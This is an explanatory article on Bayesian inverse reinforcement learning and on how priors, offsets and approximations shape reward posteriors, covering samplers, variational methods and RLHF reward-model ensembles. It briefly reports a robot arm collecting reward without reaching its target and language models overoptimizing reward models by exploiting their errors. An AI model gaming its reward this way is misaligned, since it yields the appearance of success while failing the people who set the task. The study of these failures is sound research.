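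A robot-arm task showed that a reward with a higher likelihood can produce worse behaviour. The arm had to reach a target, and the inferred reward included a distance within which the arm counted as having arrived. Later in the search, the method found rewards with a higher likelihood but a much larger distance, so the arm could earn reward without coming close to the target. Its success rate fell, even though the environment hadn't changed.

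### Certain in one environment, uncertain in another

STARC, a family of reward distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, assigns equivalent rewards a distance of zero without using trajectories. It replaces each reward with a standard representative of its class of equivalent rewards, rescales the representative to length 1 and measures the distance between the results. The representative can be the equivalent reward with the smallest norm, which is also the centre of the posterior under an independent Gaussian prior. The three rewards for the two-room world share the representative (−0.47, 0.02, 0.47, −0.02), so the distance between any two of them is zero.

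If the two actions swap effects, "stay" moves the agent to the other room and "switch" leaves it where it is. Under the reward for being warm, the best action is now "stay" in the cold room and "switch" in the warm one. The penalty reward still gives −0.9 for those two choices and 0 otherwise, so under it the best action in each room is the opposite one. The representatives of the two rewards are now exact negatives of each other, and the distance between them has gone from zero to the largest possible value.

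EPIC, an earlier distance by Gleave and colleagues (2020), doesn't use the environment's transitions. It removes shaping from a reward R(s,a,s′) by calculating

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn from a fixed distribution, whether or not the transition between them is possible. If the correlation between two rewards after this step is c, their distance is √((1 − c)/2). For the warmth reward and the penalty reward, with all states and actions equally likely, c is 0 and the distance is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the same before and after the actions change, so EPIC reveals a difference that the demonstrator's environment hides. But further demonstrations in that environment can't reduce it, and the learner is again left with uncertainty that depends on the prior.

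Regret measured in one environment, like a distance tied to one environment, may not carry over to another. In the earlier example with swapped destinations, going right was known to be best before the swap, so its value at risk was zero and ActiveVaR would have stopped querying the demonstrator. After the swap, under the Gaussian prior with σ = 1, the margin for going right has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.34. The 95 per cent value at risk of going right is therefore 2.1, about twice the total preference the demonstrator revealed.

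The learner could have calculated this figure before the swap if it had known the new transitions, because the swap changes neither the posterior nor the formula for regret. A stopping rule should therefore use the regret in every environment where the agent may have to act. If that regret stays high while the regret in the demonstrator's environment is close to zero, the learner should request demonstrations in a different environment or ask the demonstrator a different kind of question.

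## Do approximate inference methods preserve what the prior says?

For the two-room world with a Gaussian prior, a short formula gives the posterior after unlimited data. Most problems have no such formula, so researchers draw samples from the posterior or fit a simpler distribution to it. Either method can distort how the posterior spreads probability among equivalent rewards. Testing predictions of behaviour won't reveal this error, because equivalent rewards predict the same behaviour.

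### PolicyWalk and the long flat direction

The sampler of Ramachandran and Amir, PolicyWalk, moves at random over a grid of possible rewards with spacing δ:

1. Start at a random grid point R and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Propose a neighbouring point R′, in which one reward is higher or lower by δ.
3. Calculate the Q-values of π under R′. If some action now beats the one π takes, update π with a few steps of policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm.
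4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′ | D)/P(R | D)), and otherwise stay at R.
5. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the sampler visits each point in proportion to its posterior probability. Step 3 saves computation because Q-values are linear in the reward while the policy is fixed, so the sampler has to replan only when the optimal policy changes.

The sampler can take a very long time to converge. In the example with one state and two actions, with β = 1, a Gaussian prior with σ = 10 and 10,000 observed choices, the posterior standard deviation is 0.03 for r₁ − r₂ but 7.1 for the average of the two rewards. The posterior is a long, thin strip, and if δ is much larger than 0.03, most proposals fall outside it. With δ = 0.03, each move shifts the average by 0.015, up or down at random, so covering the strip takes about (7.1/0.015)² ≈ 220,000 moves.

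After 10,000 moves, the average is typically only 1.5 away from where it started. If one run starts with an average of −5 and another with 5, their estimates of r₂ will be roughly −6 and 4, each with an apparent standard deviation of about 0.6. The correct answer is −1 ± 7.1. Both runs give the right difference between the rewards, so they predict the same behaviour. The starting point acts as a second, much narrower prior. More data make this worse, because a million choices narrow the strip to 0.003, and covering it then takes about 22 million moves.

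With a large step size, the sampler instead gets stuck at one reward, which a user could mistake for certainty. If δ = 0.3, r₁ − r₂ can only be a multiple of 0.3. When the difference in the data is 2, the nearest grid value is 2.1, where the likelihood is more than 20 million times as high as at 1.8. Moving along the strip takes two single-reward changes, and the sampler almost never accepts the first because it moves the difference away from 2.1.

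Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reduces this problem by using the gradient of the posterior density to propose distant points that are still probable. Bajgar and colleagues used it with PolicyWalk in their 2025 active-learning experiments, running 200 to 1,000 steps after a 100-step warm-up. In the example above, the same number of steps that each changed a single reward would hardly have moved the average.

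### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

Even with better proposals, PolicyWalk has to work out Q-values from rewards. In 2024 Bajgar and colleagues reversed the calculation in a sampler called ValueWalk. It proposes a complete set of optimal Q-values and computes the corresponding rewards from

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γE[largest Q* in s′].

ValueWalk computes rewards from Q-values in one step, without planning. It then evaluates the likelihood at the Q-values and the prior at the rewards, and accepts or rejects the Q-values and rewards together. Rewards and optimal Q-values correspond one to one, so the determinant introduced earlier converts the prior on rewards into the matching prior on Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the accepted rewards follow the reward posterior in the long run.

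ValueWalk and PolicyWalk were both run on a 3 × 3 grid with 50 demonstrated steps and an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 on each of the nine rewards. A statistical test found no significant difference between their samples for any reward. PolicyWalk needed a million samples because its successive samples are so similar, whereas ValueWalk used 1,000. This table shows how many seconds each method took to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

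| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Putting an independent Gaussian prior directly on the Q-values would be even simpler, but that is a different assumption about rewards. For the two-room demonstrator with β = 2, unlimited data then give the following posteriors.

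| Independent Gaussian prior on | R(cold, stay) | R(cold, switch) | R(warm, stay) | R(warm, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewards, σ = 1 | −0.47 ± 0.50 | 0.02 ± 0.87 | 0.47 ± 0.50 | −0.02 ± 0.87 |
| Q-values, σ = 1 | −0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.95 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | −0.86 ± 0.95 |
| Q-values, σ = 5 | −0.86 ± 0.35 | 0.05 ± 4.76 | 0.05 ± 0.35 | −0.86 ± 4.76 |

In the second row, the observer seems almost certain that the demonstrator dislikes staying in the cold and hardly cares about staying in the warm, but this apparent certainty comes from the prior rather than the demonstrations. An agent that stays put collects V(s) − 0.9V(s) = 0.1V(s) from shaping, so uncertainty about V barely affects the rewards for staying. It affects the rewards for switching much more, because the prior makes V(cold) and V(warm) independent, so they don't nearly cancel.

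For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a neural network that outputs Q-values, and evaluates the reward prior at selected states and actions. This version has no determinant correction, so the effective prior also depends on how the network maps parameters to outputs. For example, if a network represented a positive Q-value as e^θ instead of θ, omitting the correction would multiply the density of that Q-value by 1/Q. This factor can change the spread within a class of equivalent rewards, which omitting the determinant in the finite case can't do.

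### AVRIL: one Q-function for many rewards

On three control tasks, ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, the method that Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. AVRIL uses variational inference, which picks a family of simple distributions q(R) and looks for the member that maximizes

E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ P(R)).

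The KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior. If q could be any distribution, the maximum would be the exact posterior.

Chan and van der Schaar make q a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each reward. Calculating the first term exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every sampled reward, so they train one Q-network, Q_θ, alongside q and maximize the sum over demonstrated steps of

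log P(a | s, Q_θ) − KL(q ‖ P(R)) + λ log q(Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′)).

The last term favors a q that gives high density to the rewards that the Q-network implies. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call it "theoretically suspect" to learn one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards.

In their 2026 paper on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues argue that tying the rewards to a single Q-function makes the posterior variance much too small. A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the prior on a reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and both the mean of q and the reward implied by the Q-network are 0. The part of the objective that depends on the variance v of q is then

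½(1 − λ) log v − v/2,

which is largest at v = 1 − λ. The reported uncertainty depends only on λ, a setting of the algorithm, and not on the demonstrations. As λ approaches 0, q returns to the prior, and as λ approaches 1, it collapses to a point.

Bajgar and colleagues observed both extremes in a 3 × 3 grid with a prior standard deviation of 66, using a version of AVRIL that is given the transitions. At λ = 0.1, it essentially returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, the posterior standard deviation fell below 0.2 in five of the nine states, while accurate sampling gave values between 40 and 64 in those states. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. The variance may collapse well before λ = 1 because several actions share each state's reward, so several constraint terms act on the same variance.

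The prior still affects which reward AVRIL finds. Chan and van der Schaar prove that, when the constraint holds, a standard Gaussian prior adds a penalty of ½(Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′))² for each demonstrated step. They call this a sparsity regularizer, although a squared penalty favours small rewards rather than exact zeros. Among Q-functions that explain the behaviour equally well, the penalty selects one with small implied rewards. AVRIL thus keeps roughly the centre of p(V | A) but loses much of its spread.

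In a grid world, Chan and van der Schaar found that AVRIL's standard deviation was highest in the squares the expert rarely visited. This pattern is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the standard deviations are the right size.

### QVIRL: modelling the correlations

QVIRL replaces the single Q-function with a joint Gaussian distribution over optimal Q-values. For each state and action, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short vector. A kernel computes the correlation between two Q-values from the similarity of their vectors.

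One reason to model correlations between Q-values is that shifting them all by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged. Another, given by Bajgar and colleagues, is that the Bellman equation links Q-values along a trajectory. In the two-action example, with β = 1 and a Gaussian prior with σ = 1, the true posterior standard deviation of r₂ is 0.72 after 100 choices and 0.71 after 10,000. The best variational approximation that treats r₁ and r₂ as independent gives about 0.29 and 0.03. It matches the strip's narrow width but not its length, so the uncertainty that should come from the prior disappears as data accumulate.

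To compare its distribution over Q-values with a prior on rewards, QVIRL has to find the distribution of the largest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussians isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses Clark's 1961 method, which computes the exact mean and variance of the larger of two Gaussians, treats that maximum as Gaussian, and repeats this with the next action. A simpler option uses the Q-value with the highest mean in place of the maximum. If two actions have independent Q-values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their maximum has a mean of 0.56, but this shortcut gives 0, so it overestimates the preceding reward by 0.51 when γ = 0.9. Both approximations preserve a shift common to all Q-values, because adding a constant to every Q-value adds the same constant to the maximum.

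QVIRL then minimizes

−Σ log E_q[P(a | s, Q*)] + KL(q_R ‖ P(R)),

where q_R is the distribution over rewards that follows from q. The first term also uses an approximation, which depends on the variance of the difference between Q-values, so common shifts cancel there too.

This objective differs from the standard one because it averages the choice probability before taking the logarithm, which matters when there are many observations of the same state. In the two-action example, the predicted probability of choosing action 1 is 88 per cent if r₁ − r₂ is exactly 2, but it can also be 88 per cent if r₁ − r₂ is uncertain and has a larger mean. The first term is the same in both cases, however many choices we observe, so the KL term determines the result. With σ = 1 and unlimited data, the result is r₁ − r₂ = 2.3 ± 0.95, whereas the exact posterior is 2 ± 0. This objective therefore leaves too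 much uncertainty, which is the opposite of AVRIL's error.

### How well calibrated is QVIRL?

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with 5,000 ValueWalk samples in each of the 100 random 8 × 8 grids from the risk-averse planning test.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Log density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
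| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

AVRIL does badly even though Bajgar and colleagues chose its λ to minimize the distance in the first row on ten separate grids. Its predicted policy is only slightly further from ValueWalk's than QVIRL's is, but nearly half of the true rewards fall outside AVRIL's reward intervals. So accurate predictions of behaviour are weak evidence that a method's reward posterior is right.

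QVIRL's coverage is excellent, but the prior would also have done well on this test. The true rewards came from the same Gaussian as the prior, with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, so the prior's 90 per cent intervals would contain 90 per cent of them. The prior's average log density would be −2.52, only slightly below the scores of ValueWalk and QVIRL. With at most 25 observations for 64 states, the test mainly shows that QVIRL returns something close to the prior where there is little evidence. The test has too few repeated observations to show whether QVIRL becomes certain enough where there is a lot of evidence.

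In small environments with known transitions, QVIRL calculates the KL term over all states and actions, so the prior applies in unvisited states too. In continuous environments, it calculates this term only on the demonstrated transitions and any others the user supplies. Elsewhere, the uncertainty depends on how the network extrapolates. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend adding transitions from other sources, such as trial runs of the learned policy. These additions matter most for cautious planning and choosing questions, the applications described earlier, because both depend on the uncertainty in places the demonstrator didn't visit.

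The continuous version also lets the prior change during training. In Lunar Lander and a highway driving task, QVIRL learns the scale and smoothness of its Gaussian-process prior together with the posterior. The scale starts at 50 for Lunar Lander and 1 for driving, values Bajgar and colleagues chose to roughly match the size of the true rewards. Reporting only these starting values therefore omits the prior that produced the result. In the Atari experiments, the prior stays fixed.

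The Gaussian form also restricts the choice of prior. With the spike-and-slab prior in the two-action example, most of the posterior probability lies at the two points (2, 0) and (0, −2). A single Gaussian would have to cover the space between them or leave one out.

### Learning the likelihood from other tasks

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, avoid planning during sampling by estimating the likelihood from training tasks whose rewards are known. Their method scores a candidate reward using expert behavior under similar training rewards, with more weight on the closest ones. They prove that, with enough data and training rewards that cover the space, the posterior concentrates on the class of rewards equivalent to the true one, though not necessarily on a single reward.

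With few training tasks, equivalent rewards can receive different estimated likelihoods because they are close to different training rewards. The training set then acts as part of the prior. In a 2 × 2 grid with two training rewards, Mandyam and colleagues obtained a posterior more concentrated around the true reward than PolicyWalk's, which they count as an advantage. But in a task that never ends, any certainty about a constant added to all rewards must come from the prior or the training tasks. The method also scales poorly with the number of rewards and already made errors with 25 in a 5 × 5 grid.

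### Separating a prior effect from an approximation error

A user can start by running the algorithm without demonstrations, since the correct posterior is then the prior. By the calculation above, a version of AVRIL that applies one constraint term to every reward, with λ = 0.5, would return a posterior with half the prior variance in this test.

Another test is to add 1 to the prior mean of every reward. In a task that never ends, this shift does not change the likelihood. For any prior and any demonstrations, it must therefore raise every posterior-mean reward by exactly 1 and every V by 1/(1 − γ), and leave all advantages unchanged. If the estimates rise by less, the starting point or the network is limiting the change.

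To check whether a sampler has covered the posterior, users often run it from several starting points and calculate R̂. This compares the variation between runs with the variation within them, and should be close to 1. They should calculate it for the rewards or V as well as for the action probabilities. In the two PolicyWalk runs above, R̂ would be close to 1 for r₁ − r₂ but above 10 for r₂.

With simulated demonstrators, the user can also increase the number of observations. As they accumulate, uncertainty about the advantages should disappear, although QVIRL's objective may prevent this. With a Gaussian prior, the spread of V should approach the covariance derived earlier.

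In small problems, a user can draw rewards from the prior, simulate a demonstrator for each and keep those that reproduce the observed behaviour, without using Markov chains or variational families. Ramachandran and Amir used this kind of sampling to check PolicyWalk on a 16-state problem. They plotted PolicyWalk's samples for two of the rewards next to generated rewards that had led to the same trajectory, and report that the two distributions were very close.

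If an algorithm passes these tests, the user can change the prior and run it again. The user can check the new result by reweighting the original samples by the ratio of the new prior density to the old one. When the two priors overlap enough for the weights to be stable, both methods should give the same answer, and the change from the original result is then an effect of the prior. If the answers differ, at least one of the calculations is inaccurate.

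## Does the same problem arise in reward models trained on human comparisons?

Yes, because a comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards. Developers of language models often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. They train a reward model to score the preferred answers higher, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers.

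Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a positive strength p and says that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, writing p = e^r turns strengths into rewards. For two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)])).

This is the Boltzmann likelihood with γ = 0 and β = 1, where the prompt is the state and the two answers are the actions. Adding any number C(x) to the rewards of all answers to a prompt x leaves every probability unchanged, so each prompt has its own unidentified offset, which corresponds to V(s).

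### Two reward models that agree on every comparison

In this example, people compare answers A and B to one prompt and answers C and D to another. The last three columns combine the two models' scores.

| Prompt, answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1, B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 2, C | 1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | 4 |
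| 2, D | −1 | −5 | −3 | −5 | 4 |

Both models predict that people will prefer A to B and C to D 88 per cent of the time, so no comparison of these answers can favour one model over the other.

The offsets do no harm as long as we only choose between answers to the same prompt. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the original language model π₀. Its solution is

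π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ),

and C(x) cancels when we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

The scores can mislead when compared across prompts. The variances suggest that the two models disagree more about the second prompt, although they make identical predictions for both prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that the choice of offsets can give the share of score variation that lies between prompts any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In the table, this share is 20 per cent for model 1 and 94 per cent for model 2. If someone used model 2 to select the best answers from a pool covering many prompts, the selection would depend mostly on which prompt each answer belonged to. Training on ratings of single answers avoids this, because the loss then penalizes shifts away from the ratings.

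### When the members of an ensemble disagree

Researchers often train several reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores, in the hope that a language model can't exploit the errors of all of them at once. Offsets then become a problem even within a single prompt. Suppose two reward models each score response A at 1 and response B at −1, while a third scores A at −1.5 and B at 1.5. The table shows A's combined score minus B's when we add an offset to both of the third model's scores.

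| Offset of the third member | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | −3.0 | −5.22 |
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 5.89 |

The average always scores A above B by the same amount. The minimum scores B higher when the offset is 0 or −5. With an offset of 5, the third member's scores are never the lowest, so its preference for B doesn't affect the minimum. The median can also depend on the offsets. If the second member has an offset of 10 and the third an offset of 5, the third member supplies the median for both answers, and B scores 3 higher than A. The cause is the same as for CVaR, where a common offset changed which cases counted as the worst.

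Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Helping or Herding?* that the median and minimum rewards across an ensemble are "meaningless" if its reward models have different values of C(x), a constant that can be added to every reward for a prompt x without changing the predicted preferences.

### What takes the place of the prior

Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, studies a related case, in which a KL-regularized update of the kind above is exactly a Bayesian posterior. He proves that even complete knowledge of the probabilities before and after the update determines rewards only up to a constant for each context. Fixing that constant requires what he calls a baseline convention. In reward models, the training procedure usually sets the offset through such a convention, though few users would think of the convention as a prior.

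If a reward model stored a separate number for each answer, every training step would raise the preferred answer's reward and lower the other's by the same amount, so their average would never change. Something similar happens when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Plain gradient descent changes the weights only along the feature differences between compared answers. In all other directions, each member of an ensemble keeps its random starting weights, so the ensemble's spread there equals the spread of the initialization, however many comparisons there are. This holds only roughly for real networks, because their features also change during training.

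Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, like the penalties on squared rewards described earlier. With fixed features, every ensemble member then converges to the same MAP estimate, so the ensemble has no spread. The exact posterior under the same prior would stay as wide as the prior in directions that the comparisons don't constrain.

Eisenstein and colleagues centre the rewards by subtracting η(r⁺ + r⁻)² from the training objective for each pair, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. (They print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would push the rewards away from zero.) The likelihood doesn't depend on the average of the two rewards, so in a flexible enough model any positive η makes that average zero. This aligns the rewards of the ensemble members, since they all learn from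 the same pairs. But the resulting level depends on which answers people compared. If A beats B by 2, A's reward is 1, but if people had compared A with an answer 6 units worse, A's reward would be 3. *BaseReward* (2025) tested this kind of penalty with weights of up to 0.1 and left it out of its default configuration. That is reasonable for a single model that ranks answers to one prompt, but an ensemble that uses the minimum of its members' rewards needs some way to align them.

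*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) removes C(x) exactly by subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. The subtraction is needed because the paper then applies a nonlinear function, u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Without the subtraction, the transformed advantage of A over B in the first table would be 0.57 under model 1 and 0.04 under model 2.

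The reference answer works like the economists' anchor action, and it determines where u levels off. Below the reference, u rises almost in proportion to r, and above it u soon flattens. If one answer beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent, training on raw rewards with τ = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies them by only 1.01. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the rewards of 64 sampled answers.

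The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one answer beats the references 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats them 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. The two answers have the same total raw reward, but the sum of the transformed rewards favours the first by a factor of 1.8, because it is more likely to be good in both respects.

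In their experiments, the transformed rewards produced language models that were more helpful and more harmless than those trained on the raw sum. This is evidence for diminishing returns but not for centring, because the raw sum is linear and offsets therefore had no effect on training with it.

The scale can also depend on the training procedure. If every comparison has a clear winner, larger rewards always fit better, as with a demonstrator who never errs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) models graded preferences with thresholds on the reward scale. The rewards diverged during training without a penalty on the thresholds, but stayed bounded with penalty weights of 0.1 and 1. The larger weight gave slightly less extreme rewards.

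### Experiments with ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score while the answers get worse. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its preferences, flipping 25 per cent of the labels in some experiments.

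Using an ensemble of reward models instead of a single one to select the best of up to 12,500 answers improved the final quality by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to worse answers under heavy selection, but taking the minimum reward or penalising variance between the models did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules prevented the decline when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance.

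Coste and colleagues' members may have had similar offsets, because they all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. This could reconcile these results with the table above, even though the formulas apply the minimum and the variance directly to the members' scores.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and the centring penalty, and varied more than the last layer. They pretrained five networks from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. On the two tasks with human comparisons, the accuracy of the 25 models had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. The comparisons determined how the models scored answers similar to those in the training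 data, but the pretraining seed still affected how they scored other answers.

Ensembles worked best when their members had different pretraining seeds. In one summarization test, answers chosen by the average score of such an ensemble beat the original language model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3 per cent for single models. Using the ensemble's minimum score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores.

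No ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human comparison data. The members all scored lists highly, so the variance in their scores did not reveal the error. An ensemble's spread reflects only what its designers varied, which here was the random seeds. Whatever the members share, such as their architecture and the type of pretraining data, acts like a fixed prior.

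*RewardUQ* (2026) reports that ensembles were still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. It also describes an alternative that at least makes the prior explicit. This method puts a Gaussian prior on the parameters of a single model and approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centered at its peak.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual cautious rules from one formula for the effective reward of an answer,

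−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where the expectation is over the possible rewards. It approaches the minimum as τ falls towards zero and the average as τ grows, and its first two terms are the average minus the variance divided by 2τ. This formula treats offsets better than CVaR does. If the offset is independent of everything else that is uncertain, it adds the same amount to every answer and cancels. In a small ensemble, however, each member's offset comes attached to that member's opinions. For the three members above and τ = 1, A leads B by −2.8, 0.1 or 2.0 when the third member's offset is −5, 0 or 5. The formula therefore doesn't make alignment unnecessary.

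### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for language models

Two methods apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning directly to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts AVRIL. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the reward at each token. The main text denotes the prior by p(·) but doesn't specify its mean or variance.

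Cai and colleagues want to learn the true reward of each answer, not just the difference between two answers, but their Boltzmann likelihood still depends only on differences between the Q-values of possible next tokens. Potential shaping leaves one value free for every partial text, so an answer of 100 tokens adds about 100 free values. Bradley–Terry has only one free offset per prompt. The prior and the rest of the training procedure must therefore determine the levels of the rewards.

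They tested how often the preferred answer got the higher reward, on three data sets with two starting networks. Their method beat Bradley–Terry in all six cases, by between 0.25 and 7.3 percentage points. After reinforcement learning the difference was small. On the helpfulness data, 97 per cent of the comparisons between the two language models were ties. None of these measures depends on the width of the posterior. In one ablation, they removed both the prior and the constraint that links rewards to Q-values. Accuracy fell in all six cases, but we can't tell how much of the drop was due to removing the prior.

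Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do report the width. They try to recover the objective behind a language model that reinforcement learning has made less toxic. For each prompt, they assume the trained model's answer is preferable to the original model's. The reward is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) contains fixed features of the answer o, and θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and equal variances. Since the reward depends only on the answer, there is no offset for each prompt. The comparisons still can't identify any direction of θ that doesn't affect the differences in reward between compared answers.

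Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure the posterior's width by the log determinant of its covariance matrix, and treat a steady fall as concrete evidence that the reward is becoming better identified. But the determinant is a product of variances along different directions, so it can approach zero when only one of them does, as in the example with one state and two actions. The last column uses the earlier approximation that treats r₁ and r₂ as independent, as Bou and colleagues do with the components of θ.

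| Choices observed | r₂, exact standard deviation | Log-determinant, exact | Log-determinant, independent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.72 | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | −7.7 | −13.9 |

The exact log-determinant keeps falling even though r₂ hardly becomes more certain after the first 100 choices. The approximate log-determinant falls faster because the approximation loses the uncertainty from the prior.

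The paper's ablation gives another reason for doubt. For a model with one billion parameters, the log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs was 76.0 and 75.2 per cent. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If both versions used the same comparisons, the gap in log-determinant must come from the approximation or from the amount of optimization, since each round adds 3,000 training steps. If the single round used less data, some of the narrowing is genuine, but the determinant doesn't show which directions narrowed.

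Bou and colleagues also report a lower log-determinant (−1,285) for a model with eight billion parameters and interpret it as better identification. But a larger model usually has more features, and each feature contributes a variance to the determinant. If the two models have 2,048 and 4,096 features, the usual widths for these networks, the log-determinant per feature is −0.44 for the smaller model and −0.31 for the larger one, so the larger model's posterior is wider by this measure.

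The original language model was then trained on the posterior-mean reward. The reward from the first round produced broken fragments of text, whereas rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward. This is good evidence that the later estimates captured what mattered for that task, but training on the mean ignores the width of the posterior, so the results provide no evidence about it.

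The variance of the reward did help detect unusual inputs. It separated answers to prompts with inserted irrelevant keywords from ordinary answers much better than a toxicity classifier did, and its correlation with an answer's distance from the training data was 0.989. Part of that correlation may come from the prior. Bou and colleagues standardize the features so that their training average is zero, and under their prior the variance of θ·φ(o) is proportional to the squared length of φ(o). Uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the training average even before any comparisons are used. Repeating the test with the prior's variance would show how much the comparisons added.

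## How should a prior be chosen and defended when data cannot correct it?

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, divide a prior into revisable knowledge, which data can update, and unrevisable knowledge, which data cannot. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the revisable part is p(A) and the unrevisable part is p(V | A). A rough choice of p(A) does little harm if the data are plentiful, but more data does not reduce the harm from a rough choice of p(V | A). Statisticians disagree about how to choose p(V | A), or whether to choose it at all.

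### A prior that states real knowledge

Subjective Bayesians accept that the answer depends on the prior, and ask for a prior that expresses what the researcher knows. Much of the argument about this concerns vector autoregressions, which predict several economic variables from their recent past. Each variable's prediction error mixes several underlying shocks, such as a change in interest-rate policy or a jump in the oil price. The data show how the errors vary together, but many mixtures of shocks produce the same pattern, much as many rewards produce the same choices. Economists narrow down the mixtures with sign restrictions, for instance that a rise in interest rates doesn't raise prices. Most then put a uniform prior on the rotation matrix that determines the mixture, because this seems to favour no particular mixture.

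Baumeister and Hamilton (2015), in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*, warned against this practice. According to Giacomini and Kitagawa, they showed that it can make the conclusions look more informative than they are. A short calculation shows how. Let q be the effect of one shock on one variable, as a share of the standard deviation of that variable's prediction error. With n variables and n shocks, the squares of a variable's n shares add up to 1, so the shares form a vector of length 1. The uniform prior on rotations makes all directions of this vector equally likely, which gives q a density proportional to

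(1 − q²)^((n−3)/2).

| Variables in the model | Effects that the prior favours | Probability that q is above 0.9 or below −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the largest possible | 29% |
| 3 | none | 10% |
| 6 | close to zero | 0.6% |

An economist who adds three variables to a three-variable model changes the prior on the shock's effect without learning anything about the shock. Restricting q to be positive does not change the percentages.

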